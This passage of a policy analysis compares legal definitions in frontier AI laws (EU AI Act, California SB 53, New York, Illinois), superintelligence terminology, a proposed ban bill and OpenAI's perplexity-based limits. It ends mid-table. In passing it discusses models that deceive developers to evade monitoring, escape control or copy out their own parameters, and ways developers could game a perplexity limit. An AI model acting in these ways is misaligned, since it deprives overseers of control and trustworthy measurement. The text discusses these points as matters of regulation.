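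A government evaluator would still face the limits of METR's tests, and it could have its own reasons to favour a domestic company. The 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) wanted neither companies nor governments to set thresholds alone. It would help if a public body set the threshold after consulting developers, and a separate evaluator with guaranteed access tested the models. A developer that wanted different wording would then have to persuade someone with no stake in the release.

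## Which harms do the laws name, and what separates safety from security?

Companies and regulators set capability thresholds to prevent serious harm, but laws use different terms for it. The EU AI Act refers to "systemic risk" and sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. California, New York and Illinois refer to "catastrophic risk", where the potential harm must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

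### Catastrophic risk in the state laws

Under SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above either figure. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.
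- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act, introduced as Senate Bill S. 8828, repeats California's definition almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two. New York originally used the term "critical harm", which required at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The 2026 amendment adopted California's lower casualty figure.

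The single-incident condition excludes harms that reach the threshold only when separate incidents are added together. A model that helped with a thousand unrelated thefts of $2 million each would contribute to $2 billion in losses without meeting the definition.

All three laws exclude risks from information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. They also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

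The cyberattack clause excludes attacks that have human oversight. If criminals used a model to find software flaws and write the attack code but directed each step themselves, the clause would not cover the attack, even if it caused $5 billion in damage.

### Systemic risk in finance and in the AI Act

Article 3(65) of the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

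- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", for example from a model into the products that other companies build on it.

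Financial regulators already used "systemic risk" in another sense. A 2010 EU regulation, summarised on the legal database EUR-Lex, defines it as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the wider economy. Central Banking's *Multilaterals define systemic importance* reports that the International Monetary Fund and two other international bodies adopted a similar definition when deciding which institutions were too big to fail. *Systemic Risk and the Financial System* discusses a "domino" model, in which one failure causes others, and a "tsunami" model, in which one shock hits many institutions at once.

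If a hundred banks build their lending software on one AI model with a hidden flaw, the risk is systemic in the financial sense, because the failure spreads through shared technology. If one group uses a model to make a biological weapon, the danger comes mainly from the severity of a single attack. The AI Act's definition is broad enough to cover both, although its third condition is closer to the banking case.

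The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, uses "systemic risk" in a sense further from the financial one. It lists a risk's ability to cascade or set off other risks only as a "contributing" characteristic, so a risk can be systemic without it.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) compares these uses with a third, in the EU's Digital Services Act, which lists systemic risks from online platforms without defining the term. The paper calls the AI Act's definition problematic because it depends on "the most advanced" models, and recommends dropping the condition about the EU market. The definition would still have another problem without that condition, because once many ordinary models can help with a cyberattack, the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced ones, even though it may have grown.

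### The code's four risks

The Act's examples of systemic risk in Recital 110, which *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes, include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and illegal, false or discriminatory content. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 76 experts rated 27 safety measures against four categories from the Act: critical sectors, democratic processes, CBRN risks, and discrimination and bias.

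The final code, published in July 2025, has a different set of four. The table compares them with the state laws.

| Risk | EU code | State definition of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons easier to produce | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon |
| Loss of control | Humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | The model evades its developer's or user's control |
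| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Only attacks without meaningful human oversight |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers | Not named |
| Minimum harm | None | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |

CBRN is the only category from the 2024 survey that is still a separate category. Critical infrastructure now appears under cyber offence, and democratic processes appear under manipulation. Discrimination has no category of its own.

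Developers must always assess the four risks and also look for others, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The subjects the code lists for them to consider include privacy, non-discrimination, public mental health, the environment and concentration of power. But a developer has to assess discrimination fully only if it concludes that the risk meets the conditions of Article 3(65). Those conditions require a risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and discrimination rarely is, because a weak model can be as biased as a strong one.

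Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, argues that legislators used systemic risk "as if it were already a stable regulatory concept" while specialists still disputed it. She also objects that the Act treats risk mainly as a technical property of a model and neglects the institutions that use it, even though the same model can be harmless in a game and dangerous in a power station.

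One reply is that the Commission can revise the code much more easily than the Act. The experts who led the drafting recommended regular reviews, such as every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. The code also partly answers the second objection, because it tells developers to consider the number of users, the level of human oversight and the software around the model. But the Act's definitions prevail where the two conflict, so a revision could add a fifth risk to the list but could not remove the requirement that a systemic risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Khutsishvili's criticism is therefore stronger against Article 3(65) than against the code.

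### Critical safety incidents and loss of control

Under SB 53, a reportable "critical safety incident" can be any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

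The second event is ambiguous. Suppose a failure that could have killed hundreds of people kills three. The developer could argue that no catastrophic risk materialised, because the casualties stayed below the threshold. A regulator could reply that the law defines the risk by what might have happened and requires only "harm".

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish attributed California's gap in the Hugging Face case to the compute threshold. But under these definitions, OpenAI might not have had to report the hack even if its models had exceeded 10^26 operations. Unless the hack injured someone or caused catastrophic damage, only the fourth event could apply, and that requires the models to have deceived OpenAI itself.

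SB 53 does not define "loss of control". The EU code describes it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which gives a court more guidance but leaves borderline cases. If an agent ignores a stop command for ten minutes and then obeys, its operator has briefly lost reliable control, but the code does not specify how long the loss has to last.

California's phrase "developer or user" is also a problem because, read literally, it covers a jailbroken model, which has evaded its developer's control, although AI researchers would normally call this misuse. Theft is easier to classify because SB 53 lists it as a separate event. Stolen parameters are out of the developer's control too, so the separate listing suggests that the legislators meant something else by loss of control.

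### One incident under two laws

The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition sets no numerical minimum for any of these.

The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report such incidents, but that the Commission's draft guidance on incident reporting did not address this duty. The code does address it, and sets deadlines that run from the day a developer learns of its model's involvement:

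- two days for the disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for the other harms

A cybersecurity breach is not on the Act's own list, so a developer could argue that a breach that causes little harm is not legally a serious incident, even though the code sets a deadline for reporting it.

Cedar, the invented company whose model took 2×10^26 operations to train, has signed the EU code. A logistics firm builds an agent on Cedar's model to schedule deliveries to a European hospital. Without being told to, the agent breaks into the hospital's network and deletes data, causing $40 million in damage. Nobody is hurt, and the hospital recovers within days. The table shows Cedar's duties in this case and two variations.

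| What happens | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes data, and nobody is hurt | No report, because the damage is one twenty-fifth of $1 billion | Report within five days |
| The attack also delays a treatment, which injures a patient | Report within 15 days, if this counts as loss of control and caused the injury | Report within five days |
| Cedar stops the agent before the attack and finds that the model deceived Cedar's monitoring | Report within 15 days, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably no report, because no harm occurred |

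Europe requires a report in the first case and California does not, while the reverse may be true in the third. The third case would count as a "near miss" under the EU code, which Cedar should consider when it reviews its safety framework.

The logistics firm has no reporting duty under SB 53, because it is not a frontier developer. In the EU it would have a separate duty only if its agent counted as a high-risk system. The hospital may report the attack to California but does not have to.

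The other two states would give Cedar less time. New York's 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly text also sets 72 hours from a reasonable belief, and requires a report to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general.

The first case is plausible. The Carnegie Endowment study that Ziosi co-wrote lists unauthorised access to external databases among the risks that have become documented problems since SB 53 passed. It concludes that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

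### Safety and security

In older branches of engineering, *safety* usually means protection from accidents, and *security* means protection from deliberate attacks. AI policy blurs this distinction. The EU code counts filters and refusal training as safety measures, although they are often meant to stop malicious users. Its security measures protect the model itself from theft and unauthorised access, including attempts by the model to copy its own parameters out of secure storage.

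The meanings of "safety" and "security" also vary by field. Researchers who study advanced AI tend to include weapons misuse and loss of control under safety, and some include bias and privacy as well. Cybersecurity specialists use "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from hackers. Defence and intelligence officials are more likely to use it to mean protecting the country from weapons, spies and foreign AI.

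In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute's original 2023 plan included testing for biased outputs and privacy harms. In the 2025 announcement, the government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute continued to work on loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control and acting as intended.

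The *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, which the UK's science and technology department (DSIT) wrote before the change, treats the cyber security of AI as a separate subject, alongside the work of the AI Safety Institute. British policy therefore now uses "security" both for protecting AI systems and for protecting people from them.

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name without adding "security". The old institute's broad remit included emerging risks and the known effects of AI. The department told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to look for hidden backdoors in foreign models, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that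 others had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation.

### Bias, privacy and jobs

The Center for Data Innovation says legislators did not design frontier AI laws to protect privacy or civil rights. It cites separate rules on discrimination and data misuse, including Colorado's law on automated decisions and amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act. These rules depend on how people use a system, so an employer that screens applicants with biased software can break them whether or not the software contains a frontier model.

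This division puts responsibility on the organisation that makes the decision, which is often sensible. It works less well when the bias comes from the underlying model. Hundreds of employers may then have the same problem, which makes it a systemic failure in the financial sense, and only the developer can retrain the model.

Job losses fit neither kind of law well. The state definitions of catastrophic risk count deaths, injuries and damage to property, so mass unemployment would not qualify. Under the EU code, developers are to consider "economic security", which could include job losses, but they judge for themselves whether the risk is systemic. Rules against biased hiring do not stop an employer from automating the job.

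### Anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean safety or security. It appears in the ordinary terms for food safety, cybersecurity and national security, and translators have to choose the English word from context. A Chinese statement in favour of "AI *anquan*" may therefore refer to preventing accidents, stopping hackers, protecting the state or all three.

China's 2024 technical standard for generative AI services shows how much the word *anquan* can include. The word can mean either safety or security, so some English versions of the standard's title have "security requirements" and others "safety requirements". For the same reason, the British institute's old and new names can be identical in Chinese. The standard lists 31 risks, among them discrimination, violations of privacy and content that contradicts "core socialist values". Its use of *anquan* therefore covers bias, which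 the British institute dropped from its work when it changed its name, and political censorship, which few Western researchers would call safety.

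## Is superintelligence a threshold or another name for AI?

Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a level of ability that AI might one day reach. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes it as an intellect that far outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, follows Bostrom and puts artificial general intelligence (AGI) at a lower level, where an AI matches the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult.

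Under Bostrom's definition, a system is not superintelligent if it only equals a good professional, or if it makes discoveries in mathematics but performs poorly in many other fields.

Since September 2026, the US executive branch has used a word almost identical to "superintelligence" for AI of every kind. A bill in Congress uses the term for a level closer to AGI, and OpenAI has proposed a series of limits within superintelligence.

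### The renaming order

The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The change applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to statutes. The order gives the new term the existing definition of artificial intelligence in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). That definition sets no minimum level of ability, so the new term also covers simple systems such as a spam filter trained on examples.

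The administration's main reason is that today's technology far exceeds what people imagined when they first used the term "artificial intelligence". President Trump also dislikes the word "artificial" because it "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The first reason concerns the abilities of "today's frontier systems", but the order's definition also covers old and simple systems.

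Defence reporters noted that the name already had a specialist meaning (Croxton, 2026, *'Super Intelligence'*) and that some experts found it more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

A stronger objection is that the word can no longer identify a threshold. Suppose a senator asks an official whether any American company is close to building superintelligence. The official has to make a forecast if the senator means the research sense, but companies have been selling superintelligence for decades if the senator means the order's sense. The order's term is two capitalised words, while the technology industry usually writes it as one. Nobody can hear that difference, and Roll Call printed the president's spoken words as "superintelligence".

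The order has little legal effect. It borrows the statute's definition, so it does not change which products fall under any law. But it could lead people to misread official documents. For example, a company lawyer might ignore guidance from the government's Super Intelligence Task Force, believing it concerned only hypothetical machines.

### Reactions in Washington and California

Giella found that officials had mostly complied by early December, though several departments used both terms. On its page about Pax Silica, a programme to strengthen the AI supply chain, the State Department calls the programme a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, and six of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names.

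Some officials also insist on the term in conversation. On 13 November, during a telecommunications failure that grounded flights across the country, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether AI might be involved. Mullin replied, "We call it 'SI' around here." Hendrix (2026), who reports the exchange in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, thought Mullin might have been joking.

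California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued a contrary order on 30 September. State agencies will keep writing "artificial intelligence", whatever "rebranded or different terminology" Washington adopts. A company that deals with both governments may therefore find that they use different names for the same product.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in December that from 2027 Congress would not adopt the term "Super Intelligence", except for a frontier language model that had reached or come close to the "high bar" of superintelligence. That exception uses the term in its research sense. No statute appears to have defined "Super Intelligence" by early December, so the term still depends on the older definition of artificial intelligence. The administration has encouraged other countries to adopt the name.

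### The definition in the ban bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It has not become law. Their summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two alternative tests for superintelligence:

- The system has, or someone could easily modify it to have, abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks.
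- The system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The first test sets a lower bar than Bostrom's definition because it requires a system only to match humans, and only across "a broad range" of tasks. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2604, described AGI similarly, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Another bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the government assess systems that have a combination of traits, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

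| Text | Term | Level compared with humans | Breadth | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Superintelligence | Greatly exceeds | Virtually all domains | None |
| S. 2604, 2025 | AGI | Potential to match or exceed | Most cognitive tasks | None |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Artificial superintelligence | Matches or exceeds | Most domains | Long autonomous operation; possible self-modification to escape control |
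| Sanders–Casar bill, first test | Artificial superintelligence | Matches or exceeds, or would after easy modification | Broad range of domains or tasks | None |
| Executive order, 2026 | Super Intelligence | No minimum | Any | None |

The summary does not specify which humans the first test refers to. If the comparison is with an average adult, current chatbots probably qualify, since they can translate, write code, summarise documents and answer questions in many subjects at least as well as most people. If it is with the best specialist in each field, far fewer models would qualify, perhaps none. "Easily" is also ambiguous, because a model that fails on its own may succeed with tools or more time to reason.

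The second test is closer to Bostrom's concern about AI that humanity could not control. Nobody can safely run it, so a regulator would have to infer the result from smaller tasks, such as evading monitoring or taking over computers.

### Would the bill ban today's models?

The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying systems that are not yet superintelligent but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) counts six such characteristics and notes that a system needs only one to be banned. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive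 humans or modify the system's own functions.

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw models already in use, citing the sponsors' announcement of the bill. The sponsors said that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the list.

A press release is weak evidence of how a court would read a statute. A developer could argue that automating "the process" of AI research means automating all of it, which the sponsors did not say today's models could do. But the alternative, "greatly accelerate", does not require full automation. Reason cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were recently improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and that AI's use in research caused most of the speed-up. That would mean AI had raised the rate of progress by at least 50%, but the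 bill does not specify whether such an increase counts as "greatly".

The clause on deceiving humans may cover even more models. Unless the bill's full wording narrows it, almost any conversational model could have the trait, because even a weak chatbot can deceive someone if a user tells it to play a con artist. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by counting only deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk.

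The structure of the bill supports a narrower reading. It would permanently ban superintelligence but temporarily pause advanced AI development until a regulator has written safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. If the permanent ban already covered every advanced model, the temporary pause would have little purpose, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a law pointless. Casar also said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a developer could sometimes keep a model after fixing it.

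Reason's claim is therefore plausible for the most capable current models and possibly for many others, though a court might not accept it. The uncertainty would matter because individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer who knew that a model might qualify and released it anyway would be at risk.

The sponsors have a reason to set the line early: a government that waits until superintelligence exists may be unable to stop it, so it needs to act on warning signs. Sanders argues that if industry leaders admit they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar objects to letting companies choose their own level of risk, which he says other industries cannot do. If the aim is to stop frontier development now, the sponsors may have meant to cover some current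 models.

Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause, possibly lasting years, may be necessary. He supports an AI agency but opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone. The Alliance for Secure AI also wants a more measured approach. These critics share many of the sponsors' worries, so they might accept a bill that applied the precursor list only during the pause.

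### Recursive self-improvement as a legal term

In November Casar posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that then does the same. He proposed a "skinny bill" on it for the next Congress, which he hoped might win Republican votes. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it, according to Reason. The closest the bill comes to a definition is its precursor about automating or accelerating AI research.

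People who want to prevent recursive self-improvement often add a qualification. Kaplan wants to avoid recursive self-improvement "without human oversight", and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned about a "fully unconstrained" form. A law would have to specify how much oversight or constraint is enough, because AI already helps build AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly involved in building their own next versions.

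Consider four hypothetical uses of AI in a laboratory:

1. **Coding assistant.** It suggests fixes to training software, and researchers check every change.
2. **Experiment agent.** Researchers choose a question, and the agent designs and runs experiments overnight. The researchers decide which results to use.
3. **Training-data model.** It writes and grades most of the data for its successor, which will do the same for the next model. A person starts each training run.
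4. **Autonomous research system.** It plans the research, trains a successor and hands over the work without asking anyone.

The table compares the bill's precursor with two possible narrower bans. One would prohibit a full research cycle without human approval, and the other would prohibit AI from doubling a laboratory's rate of progress.

| Use | Bill's precursor | No cycle without human approval | No doubling of progress |
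|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | Possibly | Allowed | Depends on its effect |
| Experiment agent | Probably banned | Allowed | Depends on its effect |
| Training-data model | Probably banned | Allowed | Depends on its effect |
| Autonomous research system | Banned | Banned | Allowed if it works slowly |

The bill defines a precursor by what a system *can* do, so how the laboratory uses it may not matter. One model could power all four products, and if it could automate AI research, a hospital might be unable to use it to schedule appointments, even though no self-improvement would take place there. A ban on self-improvement itself would not affect the hospital, but inspectors would have to find out what was happening inside AI companies.

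Requiring human approval is the easiest rule to evade. The laboratory could have an employee approve hundreds of the autonomous system's decisions a day, without time to understand them. The law would need to specify which decisions require approval and what the person must know. A rule about doubling progress avoids that problem, but someone has to estimate how fast the laboratory would have advanced without AI. Many coding assistants together might also double progress, even though none of them would do so alone.

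Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. These measurements would help a regulator, but outsiders would need to check them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how difficult that can be. METR had extensive access and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, and a prosecutor would have to prove a violation from the same kind of evidence.

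### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's leaders prefer a series of limits to a single ban. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would need adequate safeguards before each step up.

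Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had suggested a yardstick eight days earlier. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then for n tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

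Perplexity is e raised to this power. Log-perplexity is also the model's *loss*, and lower is better. Suppose a model gives the four correct tokens in a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4:

(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 4 = 1.04

Its perplexity is about 2.8, which means its average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/2 has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

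*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He wants companies to stop at an agreed limit until they reach a specified milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning.

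That limit could soon matter. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, a developer would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months instead of almost three years. The trend comes from 13 models tested on a sample of OpenAI's code. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

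### Objections to a perplexity limit

As Kaplan noted, loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes models capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The gap came mostly from o3's additional reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss might therefore have allowed nearly three years of progress.

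Kaplan also expects a limit on loss to push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could use the pause to develop better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit moved.

Developers could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z and the model gives each of those a probability of 10^-100. This would add about 0.23 to the model's log-perplexity, raising a score of 0.69 to 0.92, slightly worse than GPT-4's. An auditor would notice this trick, but subtler versions might be harder to find.

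Companies also divide text into tokens differently. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, its log-perplexity for that word is 1.39. If another model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, the word still has a probability of 1/4, but its average log-perplexity per token is only 0.69. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that Anthropic's models would look closer to a limit than OpenAI's because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. Measuring loss per character would fix this if all companies used the same test text.

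Pachocki anticipated some of these objections. He acknowledged that companies are hard to compare and that perplexity neglects later training, and he proposed combining it with "other measurements". Perplexity also has an advantage over training compute because it captures gains from better pre-training algorithms as well as from larger training runs. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing development, and could be part of a wider agreement.

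Perplexity is an awkward measure of how far AI exceeds human ability, because no perplexity score corresponds to a human level of general ability. To set the kind of limit Altman and Brockman described, companies would still have to compare models with people on actual tasks, and decide which tasks and people to use.

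## How does wording change when lawmakers and companies bargain?

The EU, California and New York each rewrote their definitions of the most advanced AI models several times before settling on the current texts. Most of the changes came from governments or companies that expected to bear the legal duties, and each change brought some models under the law or removed some from it.

### The EU AI Act from 2021 to 2023

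The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. It regulated AI systems by their *intended purpose*, the use the provider had in mind. A company selling software that ranks job applicants would have had to meet its requirements for high-risk systems. If the software ran on another firm's language model, that firm would have had no duties under the proposal, and the two companies would have decided by contract what information to share.

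National governments, which negotiate in the Council, wanted developers further up the supply chain to share the regulatory burden. A French draft of 2022 covered "general-purpose AI", meaning any system that performs generally applicable functions, such as speech recognition or translation, and has "multiple intended and unintended purposes". *Regulating AI in Undefined Terms* describes a roundtable at which most participants found this definition too broad and vague. Alexandra Belias of DeepMind wanted to add criteria such as the range of tasks a model can perform. Andrea Miotti of Conjecture, an AI laboratory, preferred "foundation models", a term AI researchers already understood. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the European Parliament, feared that everyone who worked on an open-source model would become legally responsible for its effects.

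The Council adopted its position in December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its text dropped the reference to "unintended purposes" and defined a general purpose AI system as one that its provider *intends* to perform generally applicable functions. The examples still included image and speech recognition, so the definition covered a program that only transcribed speech as well as ChatGPT. Providers would have had duties close to those for high-risk systems, but could have avoided them by excluding all high-risk uses, in good faith, in their terms of use.

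In June 2023 the Parliament moved the main duties from systems to models. It defined a foundation model as a model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Most transcription programs would have fallen outside this definition, but every foundation model would have had the same core duties, however weak it was. The EU later abandoned the definition, but California's SB 53 uses almost the same words.

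| Text | Regulated category | Speech transcription program | Ordinary language model | Most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | AI system, by intended purpose | Only in a high-risk use | Only in a high-risk use | Only in a high-risk use |
| Council, December 2022 | General purpose AI system | Covered | Covered as part of a system | Covered as part of a system |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Foundation model | Usually not covered | Covered | Covered, with the same core duties |
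| Final Act, 2024 | General-purpose AI model, in two tiers | Usually not covered | Basic duties | Basic duties and those for systemic risk |

### The dispute over foundation models

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They wanted the Act to regulate applications, while model developers would follow codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. In a history of several AI definitions for Aspen Digital, a US policy programme, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues explain that the Council feared regulation would hold back young European firms. Two of those firms, France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, had lobbied against strict rules for models. The Parliament's negotiators refused to drop foundation models and broke off a meeting over the issue.

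The Commission proposed tiers, with heavier duties for models with high-impact capabilities, and the negotiators reached a deal on 9 December. The Parliament got binding duties for all general-purpose models, including technical documentation and a public summary of training data. The three governments got light duties for models in the lower tier. Few models had reached the upper tier's 10^25 FLOP threshold by then, and apparently none released by Mistral or Aleph Alpha had. Open-source developers got exemptions from some of the documentation duties, which partly addressed Zenner's concern, but the exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

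The negotiators defined "systemic risk" much less precisely than the number. Because such a risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, it was unclear whether discrimination, a decades-old problem in automated decision software, could qualify. According to Lenhart and colleagues, people drafting the later code of practice actively debated this question. In 2025, people who had accepted the phrase in 2023 found that they disagreed about its meaning. The code gives discrimination no category of its own, an outcome closer to the three governments' position than to the Parliament's.

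The deal also left a gap between models and systems. If a teacher uses a general-purpose chatbot to grade students, that is a high-risk use. Under the Act, someone who changes a system's intended purpose in this way can become its legal provider, with duties to manage risks and keep documentation. It is unclear whether this applies to the teacher or the school. The Council's 2022 text would have given many of those duties to the chatbot's developer, who knows far more about the model but cannot foresee every use.

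Leaving details for later made them easier to revise, but companies had to prepare without them. The Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose models on 18 July 2025, about two weeks before the duties took effect. The legal definition uses the word "competently", but the Commission still did not explain how well a model must perform a task to meet that standard.

### California's SB 1047

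The May 2024 version of Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models trained with either more than 10^26 operations or enough compute to match the performance of a 2024 model above that threshold.

Startups, investors and large technology companies argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version replaced the performance test with a cost test, so the bill covered a newly trained model only if its training both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would calculate the cost from average market prices for cloud computing. A separate clause covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

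*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that the cost test had no effect at first, because any model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have cost more than $100 million in 2024.

Suppose computing has become cheaper by 2026, and a company trains a general-purpose model called Elm that year. Elm performs as well as a 2024 model trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations. The table shows three ways the company might have trained Elm.

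| How the company trains Elm | May 2024 version | Final version |
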